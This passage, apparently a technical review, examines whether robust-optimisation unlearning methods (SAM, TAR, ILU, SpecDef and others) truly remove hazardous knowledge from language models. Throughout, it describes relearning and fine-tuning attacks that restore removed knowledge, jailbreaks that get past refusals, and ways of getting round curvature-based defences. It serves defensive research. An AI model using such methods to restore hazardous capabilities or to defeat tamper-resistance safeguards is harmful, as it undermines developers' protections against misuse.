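# Limits of robust optimisation as a guarantee that knowledge has been removed from a trained model

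## What unlearning is meant to achieve, and four claims made for it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, and otherwise works as before. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most current work concerns large language models, and one strand of it borrows from robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for solutions that still work under the worst disturbance of a given size. A developer trains the model to forget in a way that survives small changes to the model's internal numbers, or a simulated attempt to reteach the material. This can make the lost knowledge harder to recover, but whether it also shows that the knowledge is gone depends on what "gone" means, and researchers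 have used the word in several senses.

### Why developers want knowledge out of a model

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still debated, and that scrapping a model at one person's request would be extreme, since it was also trained on thousands of other people's data. Copyright is a second motive, because a model can reproduce passages of a protected book almost word for word.

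The third concerns hazardous knowledge. Developers ordinarily train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge remains in the model, and users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that an unlearned model is safer because even a successful jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that has been removed.

Li and colleagues mainly had in mind models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can also filter outputs and restrict access. A developer cannot rely on these safeguards for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Whoever downloads it can remove the filters and fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose), and the developer cannot recall it. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and conclude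 that only the real absence of the knowledge gives any protection against an attacker with full access to the weights, and that no method they reviewed reliably achieves this.

The obvious way to remove knowledge from a model is to retrain it without the offending data. Researchers often call this the gold standard, but it is usually too expensive for today's largest models. Because deletion requests keep arriving, a developer would have to retrain from scratch many times, even if it handled the requests in batches. Retraining also requires someone to find the documents to remove. This is feasible for one person's records, but much less so for an ability such as synthesising a toxic molecule, which, as Bogen and colleagues point out, a model may piece together from patterns across many different texts.

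### The objective, and what the methods do with it

A language model consists largely of its weights, often several billion numbers that training has set. Together they are a point θ in a space with one dimension for each weight. The loss measures how badly the model does on some data, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that comes next. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and training repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss. Curvature is how fast those slopes change as the weights move, and it is low where the loss is flat.

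A change to the weights, δ, has a length ‖δ‖, normally the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. Adding 0.001 to every weight of a seven-billion-weight model makes a change of length about 84, and so does adding 84 to a single weight. Two changes of equal length can therefore affect the model's behaviour quite differently, which matters for any guarantee stated in terms of length.

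For unlearning, the developer names a forget set D_f, the data whose effect should go, and a retain set D_r, the data on which the model should stay good. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, give the standard objective:

minimise over θ: ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model does whatever the developer counts as forgetting. The retain loss ℓ_r is commonly the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. If λ is zero, the model can "forget" by producing gibberish.

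Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent simply takes the ordinary loss on the forget set and flips its sign, so that training drives the loss up instead of down. Gradient difference does the same and adds the retain term. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own soon wrecks the model, because the push on an example does not weaken once the model has stopped predicting it, and the weights keep drifting. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses

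ℓ_f(θ) = (2/β) × the average over D_f of log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the probability that the current model assigns to the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the ascent method multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable, so NPO gradually stops lowering the answer's probability.

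Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) with their benchmark, under the earlier name CUT. RMU acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. Its forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their original values, while its retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to theirs.

None of these losses includes a term for the knowledge that remains in the weights. Each one falls when the answers or activations on the forget set look wrong enough, and there may be many ways to achieve that. Shankar and colleagues describe one that affects NPO. Because probabilities must sum to one, lowering the probability of the exact answer raises the probability of other outputs, which can include paraphrases with the same content.

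### Relearning attacks and the usual benchmarks

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to bring the knowledge back. The attacker starts from the unlearned weights and looks for a change δ that minimises a relearning loss on a small part of the forget set. Fan and colleagues used NPO on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion weights, until it did badly on hazardous biology questions. They then fine-tuned it for a single pass over 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set, and found that this could undo the unlearning and bring back harmful answers like those of the original model. Such an attack may uncover what the weights still held, but it also teaches the model whatever the attack data contain. For this reason, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to using relearning speed as a test. Without a reliable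 baseline, the number of steps needed to relearn the information cannot show whether it had been hidden or removed.

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues describe a set of 4,157 questions, but the counts in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) add up to only about 3,670, with about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. To keep the benchmark safe to publish, the questions cover precursors and neighbours of the truly dangerous material, so WMDP measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. An unlearning method does well if it lowers accuracy on WMDP while preserving accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

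MUSE uses Harry Potter books and BBC News articles. It tests whether the model still continues the text verbatim, still answers questions about the content, and remains useful on other text. Papers continue to report results on both sets, as *UnlearningSoup* (2026) does. TOFU instead uses biographies of 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the biographies enter only through fine-tuning, researchers need little compute to produce the retrained reference, the model that training without the forget set would have given.

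Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, examined what the scores mean. TOFU's main measure calculates the probability each model gives to the right answer relative to wrong ones, then tests whether the unlearned model's ratios resemble those of the retrained reference. MUSE compares the unlearned model with a retrained one only for privacy leakage, which is how well an outsider can tell which texts were in the training data, and WMDP makes no such comparison. A low WMDP score is evidence that the model fails the questions, but a model can fail them for reasons that have little to do with the knowledge it contains.

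### Four claims

People who say that a model has unlearned something may be claiming any of the following.

1. Suppression: the model no longer shows the knowledge under ordinary questioning.
2. Local robustness: the forgetting survives every weight change smaller than a stated size ρ. In symbols, ℓ_f(θ + δ) stays below a chosen threshold for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.
3. Resistance: recovering the knowledge costs at least a stated amount of data, steps or compute under a stated attack.
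4. Removal: the released weights carry no information about the target.

Suppression is the easiest to test and, according to Yoon and colleagues, what most published scores measure. But the model with the lowest score is not necessarily the one that forgot best. A model that refuses every question about a book will have almost no overlap with the reference answers, whereas a model that never saw the book would often give a partly correct reply.

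Local robustness covers infinitely many weight changes, so no finite set of trials can establish it. Sharpness-aware unlearning, one of the robust methods, trains for an approximation of it. Resistance is always defined for a specific attack and budget. An experiment can refute it, but a failed attack supports it only for attacks of that kind. Removal is a condition on the weights that does not depend on the choice of attack, so it must hold even against methods that have not been invented yet.

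Researchers disagree about which claim a developer needs. *SoK* (2025) divides methods into removal-intended and suppression-intended ones and suggests that data-protection law may demand removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Shankar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that suppression is enough to prevent verbatim copying of protected text but hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. Specifying who holds the weights resolves much of the disagreement. Reliable suppression of knowledge about pathogens may be enough when users can reach the model only through a company's interface, but it will not be enough for long, if at all, once outsiders have the weights. Deeb and Roger, who argue for testing removal, concede that removal is more than safety strictly requires, since it could be enough to make the knowledge sufficiently hard to reach. They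 still prefer to test removal because that difficulty is hard to measure and researchers have tended to overestimate it.

### Two definitions of removal

Deeb and Roger make removal precise with a question: was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or in 1949? The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949, so that the training texts gave that year instead. A developer in each world trains a model and then unlearns the fact. If the unlearning really removed it, the two developers end up with weights that differ only by the ordinary randomness of training, and nobody could tell from the weights which world they came from. Call the answer Y, the trained weights θ and the unlearning procedure U. The condition is then

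I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one random quantity tells about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

If the two years are equally likely, Y carries one bit of information. If some method could identify the right year from the weights nine times in ten, the mutual information would be at least 0.53 bits. If the mutual information is zero, no method can do better than a coin toss, no matter how long it runs or how well it is designed. This condition is much stronger than resistance, which only holds up to some level of attacker effort.

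The condition has two limits. It applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, since anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago. It also concerns the unlearning procedure across possible worlds, so the mutual information can't be calculated from a single set of weights, which is one sample from one world. Deeb and Roger's experiment, which fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others, can therefore estimate the mutual information only indirectly.

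The second definition comes from privacy research and compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference. Retraining on D∖D_f, the training data without the forget set, produces a probability distribution over models rather than a single model, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning as requiring the unlearned model to have this same distribution for every dataset and every forget set. Looser definitions allow a small, stated difference, and certified unlearning includes a proof that the difference stays within bounds.

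The definitions give different results when documents outside the forget set also support the fact. Suppose the forget set is one encyclopedia article about the World Health Organization, and a thousand other pages in the training data give the founding year. The retrained reference will very likely answer 1948. An unlearned model that matches it perfectly satisfies the second definition, but it must give the same answer, and its weights still hold nearly the whole bit. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point with shapes. Their forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the data has plenty of circles but few stars. A model retrained without the forget set gets the star wrong but still recognises the circles. They propose "untraining" for matching this reference, and would reserve "unlearning" for matching a model that never saw any example of the concept.

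This also happens with real text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected the 50-token sequences that each could complete word for word from the first half. The 1.6-billion-weight model could complete 151,598 of them. They then removed these sequences from the training data and retrained from scratch. When they removed only exact matches, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. When they removed every window of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the figure fell to about 1%. The remaining sequences that they traced had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and those left under the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So even a model retrained from scratch, the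 gold standard for unlearning, can reproduce text from its forget set, depending on where the developer drew the boundary of that set.

Replacing the model's weights with random ones produces the reverse failure. The mutual information drops to zero, but the resulting model is useless and looks nothing like the retrained reference.

In one case, when the forget set includes every document through which the answer reached the training data, exact equality with the reference guarantees zero mutual information. The remaining data is then the same in the 1948 world and the 1949 world, so the retrained models have the same distribution in both, and so does any unlearned model that matches them. TOFU comes close to this case by design, because no web page describes its invented authors. WMDP does not, because developers who apply unlearning to a pretrained model often do not control its training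 data or know which texts produced the hazardous knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the forget sets in use may not have been part of the training data. For such a model, nobody can say which retrained reference to compare it with. Deeb and Roger's condition does not need a reference, but they designed their test for separate facts, and it does not cover a skill such as writing code.

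Some links between the four claims hold by definition. Local robustness includes suppression on the questions the forget loss covers, because the allowed weight changes include no change at all. And if the weights carry no information about an unguessable fact, questioning the model alone cannot reveal it. The links that matter for robust unlearning are less obvious: whether forgetting that survives every short weight change is also hard to undo, and whether showing either resistance or removal supports the claim of the other.

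## What robust unlearning objectives promise

Some robust unlearning methods train for local robustness, while others simulate a longer attack and train for resistance to it. Both control a loss, measured either at the released weights or at weights a hypothetical attacker might reach. What a developer can conclude about the knowledge depends on the choice of loss and the assumptions about the attacker.

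### From an attacker to a penalty on slope

Fan and colleagues begin with the relearning attacker. If the attacker's loss is the forget loss with its sign flipped, the attacker is looking for the weight change δ that makes the forget loss as large as possible, and the developer can train against the worst such change:

minimise over θ: [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ; D_f)] + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

Adversarial training has the same structure. It makes image classifiers more robust by training them on the worst small change to each picture, whereas robust unlearning changes the weights. The bracketed term is also the objective of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a 2021 method for helping models do well on new data. SAM keeps the loss low throughout a neighbourhood of the final weights.

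Nobody can search a ball in seven billion dimensions, so SAM replaces the forget loss inside the ball with a straight-line approximation. Write g for the gradient of the forget loss at θ. Then

ℓ_f(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum, over all weights, of slope times change. For a δ of given length this sum is largest when δ points along g, and it grows with the length, so the worst change uses the whole budget:

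δ* = ρ g/‖g‖

For this change g·δ* equals ρ‖g‖, and the inner maximum disappears:

ℓ_f(θ + δ*) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖g‖

The robust objective is therefore roughly the ordinary one plus a penalty on the length of the gradient. Suppose two settings of the weights both have a forget loss of 0.2, but their gradients have lengths 1 and 50. With ρ = 0.01, the penalised losses are 0.21 and 0.70, so training favours the flatter setting.

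Lowering the penalty involves curvature because the gradient of ‖g‖ is Hv, where v = g/‖g‖ is the direction of the gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Hv measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move along v. The algorithm doesn't need to compute all of H, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for seven billion weights. At each update, it computes the gradient on a forget example, moves the weights a distance ρ along it, computes the gradient again, and moves back. It then updates the weights with this second gradient and the gradient of the retain loss. The second gradient is approximately g + ρHv, so it already includes the curvature.

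Fan and colleagues conclude that training drives Hv towards zero and so smooths the forget loss, but the equations show only that the objective favours small gradients. If we ignore the retain loss, training settles where g + ρHv = 0, which means ‖Hv‖ = ‖g‖/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the curvature term Hv is then a hundred times as large as the gradient g. Hv reaches zero only if g does too, and v, the direction of g, is undefined there. A point with a small gradient can still have considerable curvature around it.

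They also tried four other ways of flattening the forget loss. The gradient penalty adds ρ‖g‖ to the loss, and curvature regularisation adds a multiple of the difference between the gradients at θ and at a point slightly further along v. Random smoothing replaces the loss under the worst weight change with the average loss under random changes, which they estimated from three draws. If each weight's random change has variance σ², this average is approximately ℓ_f(θ) plus σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so it penalises curvature but not slope. Weight averaging doesn't change the loss, but averages the weights from several late points in training. In their WMDP runs, they averaged every five steps from step 100 of 125.

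### What flatness leaves open

If a developer could show that the inner maximum stays below a threshold, that would be local robustness by definition. Training with SAM does not show it. It evaluates the forget loss at one point of the ball, and the loss at one point can't exceed the maximum over all of them. A low value is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. Calculus supplies one if no curvature inside the ball exceeds some number L:

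ℓ_f(θ + δ) ≤ ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖g‖ + Lρ²/2 for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

But Fan and colleagues give no value for L. When they combined SAM with RMU, they also perturbed only the first seven of the model's 32 layers, although an attacker can change all 32.

The assumed attacker is also unrealistic, because people who fine-tune a model normally use the ordinary training loss, not the forget loss with its sign flipped. With NPO the two can have very different slopes, because the factor 2r^β/(1 + r^β) in NPO's gradient shrinks as a passage becomes improbable. Suppose β is 0.05, the top of the range that Fan and colleagues searched on WMDP, and unlearning has made each of 200 tokens in a passage about 2.7 times less likely. Then r is e⁻²⁰⁰, r^β is e⁻¹⁰, and the slope of the NPO loss is about one eleven-thousandth of the slope of the attacker's loss at the same weights. The penalty then has almost no slope left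 to reduce, while the ordinary training loss may still be steep.

There is some evidence that SAM also flattens the ordinary loss. Fan and colleagues plotted this loss around the unlearned weights, and the surface was visibly smoother with SAM than without. However, they varied the weights along two random directions, and in billions of dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one an attacker takes.

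The radius is a further problem. Fan and colleagues chose ρ = 0.01, and a calculation that is not in their paper shows how small this is. Assume that an attacker fine-tunes every weight of a seven-billion-weight model with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides a running average of each weight's slope by a running measure of that slope's size. On the first step the two cancel, so nearly every weight moves up or down by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the first step has length

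0.00001 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.84

or some 84 times ρ. The attacker has left the ball before using a second batch of data. To stay inside it for even one step, the learning rate would have to be below about 0.00000012.

The optimiser and the learning rate in this example are assumptions. The paper's appendix gives learning rates between 0.0000025 and 0.00001 for unlearning on WMDP, but neither the optimiser nor the learning rate of the relearning attack. At the lowest of those rates, the first step would still be 21 times ρ. It would be shorter if the attacker froze most of the weights or began with a reduced learning rate, and plain gradient descent would take a step of a different length altogether. Leaving the ball also doesn't mean that the forgetting fails, only that the objective no longer covers it. (Length is a questionable yardstick in any case, because it depends on how the weights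 represent the function.)

Developers cannot simply make ρ larger. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the model's score on the retained material from 35.5 to 23.9. Local robustness is also limited in principle. The original model lies at a finite distance from the unlearned one, so a single weight change of that length restores all the removed knowledge. Even perfect removal would not avoid this limit, since some weight change would turn a model that never saw the forget set into one that knows the material.

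Conversely, a model can have a low forget loss and still fully reveal the answer. In the example of the World Health Organization's founding year again, suppose an unlearned model gives 1948 a probability of one in a billion and the neighbouring years a few per cent each, and that these probabilities hardly change anywhere in the ball. The forget loss is then very low at every allowed setting of the weights, yet anyone can find the answer by looking for the year with a far lower probability than its neighbours.

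In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) apply the same min-max problem to models that describe images and sometimes report objects that are not there. They found that these hallucinations quickly return after a little relearning, and infer that ordinary unlearning had only suppressed them in a sharp minimum. They call the result of their own training "a robust removal stable within a neighborhood of parameters", which can blur the distinction between stability and removal. Even if a sharp minimum did show that something remained, it wouldn't follow that a flat one shows complete removal.

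### Other simulated attackers

One remedy for the small radius is to simulate a real fine-tuning run. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will behave after further training. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts from a model that they have already trained to turn hazardous text into random activations. They then minimise

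λ_TR × average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the set of weights an attacker would reach from θ. Each of the 750 updates for hazardous knowledge includes a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps. At intervals along the way, the algorithm computes the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss L_TR on a separate batch of hazardous text. It applies the sum of these gradients to the weights from before the attack, together with a gradient that preserves general ability. An exact calculation would trace how a change in the starting weights alters all 64 steps. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, which makes the calculation affordable but the gradient only approximate.

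When Tamirisa and colleagues chose L_TR to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker soon recovered. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Training for high entropy after the attack eventually blocked the attacker throughout the simulated run. In one test attack, the entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, so the model was guessing almost evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. A model that merely lacked the biology would have begun to learn it from the attacker's text. They also report that models which withstood an attack had poor general accuracy afterwards, so honest users would have to keep hazardous text out of their fine-tuning data.

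TAR is designed to resist attackers with a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the pre-training compute, who could train a model without the safeguard anyway. Because the objective averages over a chosen set of attacks, it gives no assurance against other kinds. Attackers broke an earlier version by fine-tuning first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, and the developers responded by adding that attack to training.

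Knowledge can also come back by accident, when a user fine-tunes an unlearned model for an unrelated purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, design for this case. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

λ × [the derivative of ℓ(w∘θ; D) with respect to w, at w = 1]²

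D is a harmless dataset, usually school maths problems, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output scores. If the derivative is zero, slightly scaling the scores would not improve the model's loss on the maths. The term comes from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for finding one model that is optimal on several datasets at once, where it provides a test of optimality that takes little compute. The idea is that if a model is already at a stationary point of the fine-tuning loss, fine-tuning will not move it back towards the forgotten material.

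The penalty constrains very little, though. Scaling the scores is equivalent to scaling the last layer, which is only one of billions of directions in which the weights can move, and the maths loss may be steep in the others. The support for the mechanism is mainly empirical. Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. The cosine of the angle between them was −0.41 for plain NPO, so fine-tuning partly reversed the change made by unlearning. With ILU it was 0.09, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. This fits the claim that harmless fine-tuning does not undo the unlearning, but an attacker can choose training data that move the weights directly back. ILU does train much faster than TAR. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, training took about 15 minutes for plain NPO, two hours for NPO with ILU, and 124 hours for TAR.

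In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) present PRISM, a method that guards against jailbreak prompts as well as weight changes. They first train a probe, a small classifier that detects harmful text from the activations of one layer. During this training they also shift each activation slightly in the direction that most increases the probe's error, so that the probe learns to recognise disguised material. They then freeze the probe and train the language model until the probe classifies the model's activations on the forget set as harmless. This second stage combines the probe's loss with an NPO-style loss inside SAM's min-max problem.

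Yan and colleagues say they aim to increase the "relearn margin", the smallest weight change that brings the unwanted behaviour back. A proven lower bound on this margin would establish local robustness. SAM's inner step does not provide one because it tests only a single weight change of preset length. Activations that satisfy one frozen probe may also still hold the material in a form that another probe could detect.

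Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make slow relearning itself the goal, mainly for image models. They consider the curve of a model's error on the forget set as somebody retrains it on that set. Their relearning convergence delay is the area between this curve and the lowest error that retraining can reach, so a slow recovery gives a large value. For gradient descent on a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, they prove that

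0 ≤ delay ≤ κ × (forget-set loss after unlearning − lowest reachable loss)

where κ, the condition number, is the largest curvature at the unlearned weights divided by the smallest. Here the loss is the ordinary one, which is high when the model does badly. Their method tries to increase both factors on the right.

Raising an upper bound on relearning time does not make relearning slower, however. The theorem limits how long relearning can take, which helps the attacker. A defender needs a lower bound, and the one in the theorem is zero. For example, κ is huge when the loss forms a long valley that is steep across and almost level along its floor. If unlearning has pushed the weights up the steep side, gradient descent with the theorem's step size returns them to the floor in a single step. The theorem also does not directly apply to language models, because their losses are not convex.

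Tran and Woo also gradually overwrite the weights, which flattening does not do. At each step they multiply the weights by α and add fresh random weights scaled by 1 − α, while lowering the loss on the retain set and raising it on the forget set. If α were 0.99, 500 steps would leave less than 1% of the original weights, apart from whatever the gradient updates restored. Overwriting can destroy information, but the delay measure does not show how much.

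The attacker's gradient is the direct target in the work of Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They point out that unlearning methods usually control what a model outputs at release but not the gradients that new hazardous text will produce. They assume that only some directions in weight space affect the forbidden ability, at least for small changes. If an attacker takes one small step with learning rate η, the gain in that ability is then at most

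η × L_F × (length of the attacker's gradient along those directions)

plus terms of order η². L_F limits how fast the ability can change with the weights. Two models with identical outputs can have very different gradients of this kind.

Many activation functions in language models are almost level for strongly negative inputs, so hardly any gradient passes through a unit in that state. The method uses this property to shrink the gradients that forbidden text produces. The developer trains a throwaway copy of the model on sample forbidden text and notes which units' inputs rise. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains the model so that those units receive strongly negative inputs on such text. The bound covers only one small step, and an attacker who controls the training code could substitute a different slope for the level part of the function.

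One of the experiments behind this method tested resistance to learning in a model that had no relevant knowledge to remove. The researchers trained a two-billion-weight model on TOFU without 20 of its authors, then taught it facts about those authors while blocking the gradient through a selected tenth of the units in each layer. The block did not change how the model computed its outputs, but it reduced what the model gained from the training by about 24%. Since the knowledge was absent with or without the block, this kind of resistance is no evidence that anything has been removed.

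### The case for these defences

The loss may stay flat beyond the radius within which training enforces flatness. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, models trained with SAM kept more of their forgetting than plain NPO models under attacks that, if they resembled the example above, left the ball immediately. TAR also resisted many attacks much longer than the 64 steps it trained on. These results are a good reason to take the methods seriously, but the min-max problem does not explain protection that reaches 80 times further than ρ, so the developer has to find the limits of that protection by experiment.

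Proponents of robust unlearning can also reply that making attacks harder helps even without proof that the knowledge is gone. Many people who might misuse a model have little skill or computing power, and a defence that stops them is useful even if an expert can break it. Tamirisa and colleagues claim only that tamper resistance increases the initial effort adversaries need. They acknowledge that adversaries can eventually get around it, and they recommend it as a supplement to other measures. With open-weight models, though, the benefit may be short-lived, because a single expert who restores the knowledge can publish the result.

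## Proofs that resistance and removal come apart

Very small mathematical models show that a model can resist relearning without having lost the knowledge, so slow relearning does not prove removal. They also show that removal does not guarantee slow relearning. These models are far simpler than any language model, but a general guarantee must hold in simple cases too, so a single counterexample refutes it. Experiments are needed to find out how often the same thing happens in large models.

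### The same function with different curvature

If a model with two weights, a and b, turns a number x into abx, then doubling a and halving b changes both weights but not their product, so the outputs stay the same. A change like this, which alters the weights but not the function, is called a function-preserving reparameterisation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) studied the same rescaling in networks whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer of such a network by a positive number α and dividing the next by α does not change the network's outputs. Dinh and colleagues were examining a popular explanation of why neural networks do well on new data, which is that training finds flat minima. They proved that at any minimum with some curvature, rescaling can make the largest curvature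 arbitrarily large without changing any output.

Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, outputs abx, where x is always 1 or −1 and the right output is x itself. The squared-error loss is then ½(ab − 1)², which is lowest wherever ab = 1, and the largest curvature at such a point is a² + b². This is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. A developer who moved the weights from the second setting to the first would cut the curvature about fiftyfold without removing any knowledge, because the model's outputs are the same at both.

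Rescaling doesn't change the information in the weights either, because anyone who knows α can reverse it, and a reversible change of variables preserves mutual information.

Relearning speed does change. Suppose the right output is x in one possible world and −x in another, and that unlearning has shrunk ab from 1 to 0.01 in the first world and from −1 to −0.01 in the second. The outputs are close to zero in both, but the sign of ab still identifies the world, so the weights retain the whole bit of information. The table shows four versions of the model from the first world. An attacker fine-tunes each one on the right answers by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, and succeeds when ab reaches 0.5.

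| a | b | Length of the shortest weight change that brings ab to 0.5 | Steps until ab reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | the weights diverge |

All four versions give the same outputs and carry the same bit. If recovery means reaching 0.5, the version with a = b = 0.1 is locally robust for every radius below 0.86, and the version with a = 10 only for radii below about 0.05. Local robustness therefore depends on both the function and how the weights represent it. The attack fails outright on the version with a = 10, but an attacker who lowers the learning rate to 0.01 succeeds in one step.

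### SpecDef

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, turn that kind of divergence into a deliberate defence. They start from classical results on how many steps an optimiser needs. For a convex loss whose curvature never exceeds L, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to come within ε of the minimum after about

√(2Ld²/ε)

steps, where d is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. Multiplying L by 100 multiplies this number by ten. Gradient descent overshoots when the learning rate exceeds 2/L, so one very steep direction forces the attacker to take small steps in every direction.

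Rosati and colleagues also reject two other defences, trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum and moving the model far from the weights the attacker wants. Bad minima seem to be rare in deep networks and are hard to find, and an optimiser that adds random noise can escape them. They reject the second defence because a pretrained model is usually already close to good weights for a new task. They also doubt that flattening the loss alone would help, because lower curvature lets the attacker use a higher learning rate. This seems to conflict with the reasoning behind SAM because SAM assumes an attacker who can move the weights only a fixed distance, while theirs can choose any learning rate.

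Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises the curvature of the loss by changing the weight matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are the stretch factors. They prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the surrounding layers, so raising that singular value enough forces the curvature up unless those factors are close to zero. SpecDef multiplies the top few singular values of some layers by a large number and adds a layer next to each that cancels the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same except for rounding errors. On a 20-billion-weight model, deforming ten layers took under 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of one billion, the benchmark scores they report moved by no more than a point.

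They tested SpecDef on a Llama model with eight billion weights that had already unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 raised the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions above 60% in about 26 steps. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, training broke down after about a dozen steps at all five learning rates they tried. They stopped each run when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled, and they count this breakdown as a success for the defender.

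SpecDef does not require any unlearning beforehand. A developer could apply it to a model that answers every WMDP question correctly, and the model would still answer them correctly while resisting the same fine-tuning. In that case, the resistance would not be evidence that knowledge had been removed. SpecDef also obstructs fine-tuning on any subject, not only hazardous ones, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

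### How far curvature can protect a model

Like Tran and Woo's theorem, the formula above gives only an upper bound, and the attacker may need far fewer steps. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, raise this objection to curvature-based defences in general. In the two-weight model with a = 10, for example, high curvature gives no protection once the attacker adjusts the learning rate.

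They also derive a lower bound, for gradient descent on a loss that curves upwards in every direction, which again leaves out language models. Call the gap between the current loss and the lowest reachable loss the excess, and let κ again be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For all but very small learning rates, the excess after t steps is at least

(1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ × the initial excess − a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths along the attacker's path

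With κ = 1,000 and t = 100, the factor in front of the initial excess is about 0.74, but the term subtracted from it can easily be larger. High κ protects the model only if the gradients also stay small throughout the attack, so Nguyen and colleagues train for both. The developer can measure the gradient at release but cannot directly control the gradients later in the attack.

Some of the SpecDef experiments support this. One used Muon, an optimiser that keeps the singular directions of the gradient and ignores their sizes. At one learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 reduced the average relearning time from 316 steps to 140, although the runs varied widely. Rosati and colleagues explain that a moderate multiplier enlarges the gradient without making training unstable, so relearning can speed up. SpecDef protects a model only when the multiplier is large enough for training to diverge.

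An informed attacker can get round even that. The proof begins by asking which parts of a network could supply unlimited curvature, and it makes the following assumptions:

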